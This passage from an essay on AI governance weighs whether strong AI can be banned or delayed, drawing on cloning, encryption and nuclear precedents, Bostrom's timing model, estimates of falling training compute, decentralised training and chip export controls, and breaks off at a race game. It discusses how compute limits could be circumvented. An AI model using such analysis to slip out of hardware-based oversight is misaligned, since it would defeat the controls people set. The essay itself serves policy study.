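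Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded for a simpler reason, which is that hardly anyone wanted the technology. WIRED did describe a rich, grieving father who wanted his son back, but a few such customers could not sustain an industry. The case of cloning also counts against the prediction on Fight Aging! that a determined group will complete the work once the tools are cheap enough. The tools did improve, and in 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced that they had cloned two macaque monkeys. However, the prediction has no deadline, so cloning cannot refute it.

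One scientist did break the rules on human heredity. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered as embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The change was in the germline, so the girls could pass it on to their children. A third child with edited DNA was born later. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

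Embryo editing was hard to police because an embryo laboratory or fertility clinic looks the same from outside whether or not its staff edit genes. The authorities acted only after the twins were born, and they could identify He Jiankui easily because he had announced the births himself. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In the United States, Congress has attached a clause to the FDA's budget since 2015 that stops the agency from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. One agency can therefore block every legal attempt in that country.

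The bans did not prevent the first edited babies, but no industry followed. Demand may be growing, since parents who carry a serious genetic disease have a stronger reason to want editing than almost anyone has to want a clone. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

### Encryption

The American government had much less success with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its attempt to restrict the RSA method in the 1970s failed. In the early 1990s it still classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Officials worried that criminals and foreign governments would send messages that American agencies could not read.

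A longer key is stronger because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. American companies could generally export software with 40-bit keys, which have 2^40, or about a trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used spare time on about 120 computers to try the keys for a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser, and he found the right one in eight days. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken him up to 2^88 times as long with the same computers.

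Strong encryption was already available abroad by then. Phil Zimmermann had released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters also published the program's code as a printed book, which anyone could legally take out of the country and scan. Another government plan, the Clipper chip of 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls while allowing the government to obtain the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the export restrictions.

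The US government could restrict encryption only for people under American law, and programmers elsewhere could write their own. One person could do the work on an ordinary computer, so inspectors had nothing to find. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption to protect their customers' money. Sandberg attributes the failure of the restrictions mainly to how easily code spreads and the growth of trade on the internet.

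But Netscape obeyed the controls, so people outside the United States who used American browsers had weak encryption for several years. This fits Sandberg's observation that bans affect companies and professional researchers more than they affect hackers and criminals. Companies fear lawsuits, and researchers want funding and respect.

### When bans work

Sandberg compared these and other attempts to control technology and found that "none of the bans have been watertight." He found that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or has an obvious use, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers.

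Some of his less familiar examples help explain the pattern. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Determined gamblers found ways round the law, but no large online gambling market developed for American customers, because the payments had to pass through a few regulated companies. Recreational drugs, by contrast, can be made in small laboratories and many people want them, so use is widespread despite bans and decades of police work. The bans did greatly reduce scientific research on the drugs.

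Governments have also banned a few weapons before armies came to depend on them. A 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people, and a 1977 convention prohibits hostile modification of the weather. These bans were easier to adopt because armies showed little interest in blinding lasers, and the cloud seeding that the United States had tried in Vietnam was unreliable.

Sandberg does not say whether a ban needs all three favourable conditions or only one. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition but not the second, and the ban on them has partly held. Human cloning meets the second, and the ban on it has held almost completely so far. Sandberg drew his patterns from brief descriptions of cases he chose, so they are closer to informed rules of thumb than to tested laws. The reasoning also risks being circular, because it is easy to infer that demand for a technology was weak from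 the fact that nobody built it.

Matthijs Maas, who has studied technological restraint for its lessons about AGI, compiled a longer list of possible cases. He subjectively rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case transfers to AGI. Any such list probably omits many refusals, because projects abandoned early leave few records.

Frontier AI meets Sandberg's infrastructure condition for an easier ban, at least for now. But demand for it is not weak, and no single body could decide on a ban, because the United States and China would both have to agree. If developers learned to build strong AI on ordinary computers, it would be much more like encryption.

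Sandberg is pessimistic about permanent bans. He expects that somebody will sooner or later develop dangerous technologies that need little equipment, even if it is illegal, because any large group contains a few outliers. He also points to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to steer when it is new but hard to change by the time people understand its effects. He would therefore put more effort into developing protective technologies first. Vaccines, for example, could have been developed before long sea voyages, and he argues that they would then have prevented the great epidemics that followed the Europeans to the Americas.

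### Whether the refused technologies were easy to give up

Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power and cloning were easy to give up, because coal or gas can replace nuclear power, and cloning would take decades to yield benefits. They add that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

AI Impacts' figures partly support them. A loss of $1–10 billion a year from nuclear power is small for a large economy. The estimate for geoengineering is about a thousand times larger, but the whole world would share the benefit, and most of it lies in the future. Korzekwa says he is not surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering, because global warming has not yet become very costly. He is more surprised that so few people have even researched it.

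But a society can create a substitute, as governments did when they subsidised wind and solar power. Drago would like AI developers to do something similar by building systems that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Such systems might provide many of the benefits that people want from strong AI, but a general who feared losing the next war to a rival's strong AI would find them a poor substitute.

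Nuclear weapons are therefore a better test of the objection. Barnett and colleagues cite them as a technology with no substitute, which "many countries" built despite efforts to stop them. But by Whitlark and Mehta's figures, more than two-thirds of the countries that have ever been able to make the material for a bomb never had one. A determinist can answer that Germany and Japan had a substitute, because the United States promised to defend them with its own weapons. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but it fits Sweden and Switzerland less well, since both gave up their plans while belonging to no military alliance.

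These countries gave up the bomb in a world where others kept it. In none of these cases did all the leading powers give up a technology that each believed would give it a decisive military advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention came closest, and the Soviet Union broke it. An agreement that nobody will ever build strong AI would therefore have to achieve more than any of these bans did, but an agreement to develop it more slowly, or to keep certain systems out of most hands, would require something governments have managed before.

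Partly restricting AI might not be enough. Korzekwa notes that the danger of most past technologies grew in proportion to how much people built. To someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a ban that prevents half of them prevents about half the harm. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, regulation that worked only as well as it has for nuclear power would be inadequate.

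## The view that the outcome can be delayed but not prevented

Slowing strong AI down is worthwhile only if the delay helps people even though the technology still arrives. Those who take a middle position think it does. They accept that somebody will probably build strong AI eventually, but think people can still affect when it arrives, who builds it, and what protection exists by then. Sandberg is pessimistic about permanent bans but calls technology "fundamentally choosable". Inventors could combine existing parts in far more ways than they will ever have time to try, so somebody always has to decide what to work on first.

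### Protective technologies first

Bostrom proposed differential technology development in 2002. Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and three colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders, who would exploit "risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing".

Sandberg describes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that require a code. A defensive technology protects people from the danger without changing its source. Large quantum computers could break nearly all of today's encryption, so cryptographers are working on methods that would withstand them. A substitute gives people the same benefit with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying ones.

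Officers resented the nuclear locks, were slow to install them, and may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often do little good when engineers add them late.

Speeding up protection has an advantage over banning a danger because it needs only one willing funder rather than everyone's cooperation. Suppose that 20 groups could carry out a harmful project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague named this the "unilateralist's curse". Now suppose that ten foundations could pay for a valuable vaccine, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 per cent.

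Funders still have to judge which technologies are protective. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks such judgements are hardest for technologies with many uses, which include AI.

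For AI, the main protective technology would be alignment, meaning methods for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Sandberg thinks people want AI so much that developing these methods in time is more plausible than giving AI up. But researchers may not be able to finish this work in advance, because they may need a system close to strong AI to test their methods on.

### What a year of delay costs

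About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose that strong AI would end death at once if it went well and kill everybody if it went badly. A year's delay would then mean 62 million more deaths, and the question is whether it would reduce the chance of catastrophe enough to outweigh them.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent now and would be 9 per cent in a year. If developers go ahead now, 90 per cent of people alive today survive on average. If they wait, 99.25 per cent survive the year and 91 per cent of those survive the launch, for a total of 90.3 per cent, so waiting is slightly better. If the risk fell only to 9.5 per cent, waiting would be slightly worse, with 89.8 per cent surviving. On this measure alone, a year's delay is better only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

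The 62 million deaths also include those from accidents, violence and infections, many of which a cure for ageing would not prevent. If such a cure prevented two-thirds of all deaths, the threshold would be half a percentage point.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026) works out a fuller version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He counts only people alive today, who in his model live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, they all die.

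If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk of catastrophe. That holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom then assumes that people can wait while researchers reduce the risk by a fixed share each year. At 10 per cent a year, for example, a risk of 20 per cent falls to 18 per cent after one year. The table shows the waits that maximise life expectancy, as given in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

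| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed. If it falls very fast, people soon have little to gain by waiting longer. If it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait while the risk stays almost the same.

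The short waits depend heavily on one simplification. Bostrom gives everyone the same constant risk of death, and to get an average of 40 more years he has to set it at 2.5 per cent a year. This is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year, because the world's population is young and most of its deaths are decades away. His formula for the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

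where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. For a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, this gives eight months. If *m*₀ is 0.75 per cent instead of 2.5, it gives more than eleven years. The right answer is probably somewhat less than that, since today's people will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but it is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

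Bostrom also considers uneven progress in safety work. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, when researchers can study that system and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent a year for the following year. The best pause at that stage is then often between a few months and a little over a year, and in many cases it is best to reach that stage quickly. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured.

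### If life extension comes late, or future people count

Suppose that treatments for ageing would follow strong AI only after thirty years of research and trials. Delaying strong AI by a year would then delay the treatments by a year, and the people who died during that extra year would miss them. People who die this year would have missed them anyway. At a steady death rate of 0.75 per cent, about 80 per cent of today's people would still be alive after thirty years. A further year of deaths among them would equal 0.6 per cent of today's population, so the threshold falls only from 0.75 to 0.6 percentage points. It could even rise, because those people would be thirty years older and more likely to die in any given year.

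The threshold falls much further if the arrival of the treatments hardly depends on AI. If ordinary medicine would find most of them anyway, and delaying strong AI by a year delayed them by only a month, the threshold would be about 0.06 points.

A long gap between strong AI and the treatments also changes who benefits from an early launch. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should generally want strong AI launched earlier, because they have less time to wait. But if the treatments came thirty years after launch, a woman of 80 would share the danger of launching early and probably die before they arrived.

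If life extension came first, everyone would face a lower risk of dying while waiting for strong AI. In one of Bostrom's examples, AGI is already available and carries an 80 per cent risk, and the best pause is 6.3 years. If the death rate had already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to take longer over AI. Research on ageing could therefore give people more time to make AI safe.

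Counting future generations changes the answer far more, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later lives. If 100 billion people would otherwise be born, and a year's delay did them no harm, the threshold would be about 0.06 percentage points. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom quotes a much larger estimate from Bostrom's own work. In 2013, Bostrom valued reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. By that estimate, an even smaller reduction would justify a delay that led to 62 million deaths.

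| What would happen, and who counts | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Strong AI ends death at once; only today's people count | 0.75 percentage points |
| The same, but with only a one-in-three chance that it ends death | 0.25 points |
| Life extension follows thirty years later, at a steady death rate | 0.6 points |
| A year's delay to AI holds up life extension by one month | 0.06 points |
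| 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 points |
| Future people count as much as in Bostrom's 2013 estimate | Less than 0.000001 points |

Even people who care mainly about future generations have a reason not to delay strong AI forever. If nuclear war or an engineered disease had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity, and strong AI would remove that danger, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021) compared these dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be rational for humanity. He added that selfish decision-makers should accept even more risk.

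### What people do with the time

These thresholds don't measure how much safer a year's delay would make AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that slower progress could give safety researchers an extra year or two, but it is uncertain how much they would achieve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a laboratory that puts all its compute into safety research for a time and then follows its original development plan up to a year late. Its supply of compute quadruples each year, so after a year's delay the plan takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the laboratory can spend much of the rest on safety.

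In Gan's main example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. A cut of 67 percentage points would justify a year's delay in every row of the table above. But the 75 per cent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the size of the cut depends on how productive safety research is. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as in Gan's main example, keeping the monthly risk below Gan's limit requires a delay of more than a year.

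A delay could also make things worse. Gan separates the danger of building a more powerful model from the danger of living with the models that already exist. If developers take the same steps more slowly and do no extra safety work, building each new model is just as dangerous, and people are exposed to the existing models for longer.

### Whether delay puts AI in worse hands

Vinge, Kurzweil and More all warned that if careful people hold back, careless ones will take over. Suppose a careful company would run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it went ahead now and 8 per cent if it waited, and that a careless rival would run a 20 per cent risk. If there is a one-in-four chance that the rival overtakes the company while it waits, the overall risk of waiting is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20, or 11 per cent, which is higher than the risk of going ahead now. In this example, waiting reduces the risk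 only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in six.

Bostrom takes this objection seriously. He also worries that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that developers would advance suddenly once it ended, or that strong AI would by then run on ordinary computers. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its own lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But that lead may be short. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

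The objection is a good reason to doubt that one company or country could cause a long delay. It is a weaker reason to doubt differential development, because a foundation can pay for a vaccine or alignment research without holding anyone back.

### Whether anyone should take the gamble

Opponents of strong AI object that people who only want to delay it have already accepted it, when they should refuse it. Haggstrom finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation leaves out consent. However, the people who would die during a long delay have not consented to the delay either, so a vote would have to settle both whether to accept the risk of building superintelligence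 and whether to accept the deaths from delaying it.

Critics in the online discussion added that some people want neither strong AI nor very long lives, and that AI might bring outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Bostrom's model omits these outcomes, and including them would make waiting more attractive. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he would not endorse as the whole truth.

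Yudkowsky and Soares are less opposed to the middle position than their call for a ban suggests. Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They disagree with him largely about how high the risk is and how quickly researchers can reduce it. People who never want strong AI disagree with all three.

Repeated delays could also mean that strong AI is never launched. Bostrom points out that if people healthy enough to wait always control the decision, they may postpone the launch each time it is due. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one developer or international body controlled the timing. Under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, he writes, the work could not continue anywhere. He regards this as a danger, but if it is a real one, people may be able to prevent strong AI.

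## Whether advanced AI will go on needing scarce hardware

A worldwide ban enforced through the chip supply can work only while training a dangerous model takes many scarce chips, and better methods keep reducing the number needed. If this continues long enough, a few people with ordinary computers will be able to train models that only the richest companies can train today.

### How fast the need for compute is falling

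Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If a model of a given ability took 9 × 10^24 operations to train last year and takes 3 × 10^24 this year, efficiency has tripled. Companies rarely train the same model with old and new methods, so researchers have to infer the rate of improvement from models that also differ in size and training data.

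*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, so efficiency rose about threefold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho's group compared how well 231 models from those years predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They took an existing formula for how prediction errors shrink as a model gets more parameters and text, and added time to it by treating a newer model as if it had more of both than it really had. Most of the group worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and two later co-founded Mechanize.

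Their estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, not later training in reasoning. It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. A researcher who worked on the estimate acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption could have biased it greatly in either direction.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that a year of better methods adds as much ability as using about six times the compute. Models soon outgrow any single test, so the researchers combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability. To find how much ability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation in the same way. Each increase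 of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points of ability on average. Among frontier models, better methods added 0.297 points a year, as much as multiplying the compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The 0.168 figure is the weak point because the three generations yield different results. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

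MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an already achieved level of AI ability falls. For each level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by the author's own judgement shows a 60-fold fall. His forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

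Estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance is falling can be badly wrong if they rest on a few models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. Developers may also train newer models to do well on the tests, which would exaggerate the progress.

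*The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Other estimates are closer to the low end. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Dario Amodei guessed about four times a year in 2025, and another group estimated about three from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

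### From a data centre to thirty graphics cards

The training run of 5 × 10^26 operations described earlier would occupy about 145,000 H100 chips for 100 days. If a good consumer graphics card averages 10^14 operations a second, thirty of them perform about 10^23 in a year, or 1/5,000 of that run. If the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor *g* each year, thirty cards will be able to produce it in a year after ln 5,000 / ln *g* years.

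The table shows this time for each rate, along with the time until a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would be enough. The last column assumes that strong AI would take 10^29 operations with today's methods, 200 times as many as the example.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 5 × 10^26 to the treaty's limit | 5 × 10^26 to thirty cards | 10^29 to thirty cards |
|---|---|---|---|
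| 3 times | 5.7 years | 7.8 years | 12.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 4.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 3.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 3.1 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |

The estimates differ by a factor of 20, but the times in each column differ by less than a factor of 4. Even at the slowest rate, today's largest runs would be within reach of a small group in about eight years, or six if graphics cards also doubled in speed every two years.

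The trend can't continue forever, though. At six times a year, the example would need only about 10^11 operations after twenty years, and a phone could train a frontier model in less than a second. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Memory may be one obstacle. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) Thirty cards with 32 gigabytes each could barely hold such a model, and training it takes several times as much memory, so anyone using those cards would have to train a much smaller model that was just as good.

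The calculation also assumes a fixed level of ability, while the most advanced systems keep improving. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued for the 4.8 years in the table's second row, the largest runs would use about 2,000 times as much compute as the example, and people with thirty cards would still be far behind.

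How reassuring this is depends on the danger. A company or an army may care mostly about being ahead of its rivals. But a model that could help someone make a deadly germ would be just as dangerous after better models existed. Strong AI is also a fixed level of ability, since people define it by comparison with themselves. Once anyone has built it, more and more groups will be able to afford it as costs fall, even if the first builder has since built something far more capable.

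### Whether small groups get the same gains

The estimates may apply better to large companies than to people with thirty cards. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations since 2012 and measured how much compute each innovation saved. The earlier estimate by Ho and Besiroglu's group implied that models had become 22,000 times more efficient by 2023. At small scales, Gundlach's group could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding estimates for innovations they had not tested.

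They traced most of the remaining gain to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer and to better balancing the number of parameters against the amount of text. Both changes help more as models get larger. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. Epoch AI reports that a simple extrapolation to 10^23 gives more than 20,000 times. A more careful extrapolation gives a gain of only 2.23 times a year at that scale, which would lengthen the eight years in the table to almost eleven. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so extrapolating to 10^23 covers five orders of magnitude that nobody tested.

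If Gundlach's group is right, a limit on compute would also slow improvements in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which AI abilities would eventually stop improving if compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. It adds that people limited to small training runs might find methods suited to that scale, as academic laboratories already do.

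Weaker models provide strong evidence on the other side. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed for a modest score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A fall of more than 5,000-fold has therefore already happened once, in a little over two years, though at a level far below the frontier. At the frontier, the paper attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance to the amount of compute.

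Some models that take little compute may get their ability from models that took much more. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the compute. Estimates of efficiency usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge saving. But a developer who relies on it cannot surpass the best existing model.

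The timing of a ban therefore matters a great deal. If governments stopped large runs before anyone had trained a dangerous model, followers would have no such model to copy and would have to rely on genuinely better methods. If governments acted later, followers could learn from the dangerous model, and the faster rates in the table would apply.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models show how soon others catch up in practice. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Its earlier measurement was three months. The gap in score was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

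The true gap is probably longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with those on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyberattack skills at six to seven months. The leading open model in that area was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

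Companies with large clusters trained these models, so the short lag is not evidence that anyone can do without chips. But it does suggest how long governments would have between the first dangerous model and the release of a similar one that nobody could withdraw. Peter Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once such a model was public, inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters. He thinks that may be prohibitively difficult, and that preventing the training would be much easier.

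### Training over the internet

People who cannot afford a data centre could pool their machines. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, which is far too much data for a home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each machine train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of its changes.

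*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest run of this kind. About twenty participants, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion pieces of text. Each participant's machines trained for 30 steps at a time, then shared an update compressed more than 146-fold. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the organisers ran a program that checked whether each update improved the model's predictions and rewarded those that did.

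The finished model correctly answered 67.1 per cent of the questions on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6 per cent for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) that users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of pieces of text, and then by six, gives a rough count of the operations, about 4.8 × 10^23. This is only a thousandth of the example run, but almost half the draft treaty's limit. Under the treaty, each participant would have had to declare its chips, because its eight B200s are slightly more powerful than the sixteen H100s permitted outside registered sites. A future network could avoid having to declare chips by using more participants with smaller machines.

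Training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that enough people will lend their chips. The best precedent is Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the network could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is a twenty-fifth of the example run but twenty times the treaty's limit.

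Training over the internet also takes more compute. Results with a few participants suggest that a network of 10,000 participants would need six times as much as a single data centre. Epoch AI therefore does not expect models trained this way to reach the frontier this decade, but it does expect some of them to fall outside rules that apply only to large data centres.

### What export controls have done

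The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese AI is the closest thing to a test of a hardware cut-off. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The government banned its sale to China in 2023. V3 took roughly a seventh of the compute estimated for GPT-4 and was the better model. DeepSeek also had a reasoning model that came close to o1, OpenAI's first, within months of o1's release. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if methods improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation.

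Chinese models have since become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone did valuable work with R1, DeepSeek's early reasoning model. They think the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

The controls have not prevented Chinese companies from building very good models, but they may have kept them slightly behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Mertens and colleagues expect developers without comparable compute to fall behind at the frontier. If the American companies had also lost their chips, DeepSeek would have had no o1 to try to match or learn from.

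A few years of leaky, changing controls on chip sales to China are also weak evidence of what a strict worldwide cut-off would do. Smugglers have brought restricted chips into the country, and nobody outside knows exactly how many. In April 2025 the American government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, and in July it decided to allow them again.

China could also escape the chokepoint by making its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. By Epoch AI's count, the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Huawei's output will probably grow, but Chinese factories still cannot buy the EUV machines that the leading factories use. Peter Barnett says new chip-making processes have taken decades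 to mature. He also considers new production much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold.

### Running models and doing research

Cheaper training has not led companies to buy fewer chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest data-centre companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, and that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Developers have mostly used better methods to build more capable models, rather than to build equally capable ones for less money.

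Many of those chips run finished models. A reasoning model may generate thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and longer reasoning often produces a better answer. If someone trained a strong AI on thirty graphics cards, and each copy needed ten cards to work as fast as a person, replacing a million workers would take ten million cards. Governments that could no longer prevent strong AI could still limit how much work it did by controlling the chip supply, although a few copies might be enough to cause some of the harms people fear.

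AI research also needs chips. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that researchers have to test ideas on big clusters because many that look good at small scale fail at large scale. The people now making training cheaper mostly work for companies that own such clusters, and losing access to chips would slow them down. But Peter Barnett points out that a model able to do AI research could speed up the discovery of better methods just by running, without another large training run. It would still have to test its ideas, and nobody knows how much compute that would take.

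### Measurements that would settle the question

Gundlach's group kept to small models because it had little compute. Repeating its experiments at 10^21 or 10^23 operations would show whether the largest gains depend on scale. Companies could publish how much they spend on training after the pre-training stage, which few outsiders can now estimate. Epoch AI also suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute, since a chip cut-off would put everyone in that position.

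A more direct test would be to give a team 10^23 operations, about what thirty graphics cards can do in a year, and ask it to match GPT-4 without using any output from a larger model. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 200 times as much compute. If the compute needed to match a given model falls at least sixfold a year, a good team should already be able to do this. If it falls threefold a year, no team should manage it until about the start of 2028.

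## Whether rival companies and states would stop together

As long as frontier AI needs scarce chips, the few companies and governments that control them could stop it. Whether they would do so depends on how dangerous they think strong AI is and on what each expects its rivals to do.

### The race in numbers

Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build strong AI and stopping, and both believe strong AI is safe. The country that builds it first gains 4 points and the other loses 8. If both stop, both score 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so scores −2 on average. The table gives country A's score first and country B's second.

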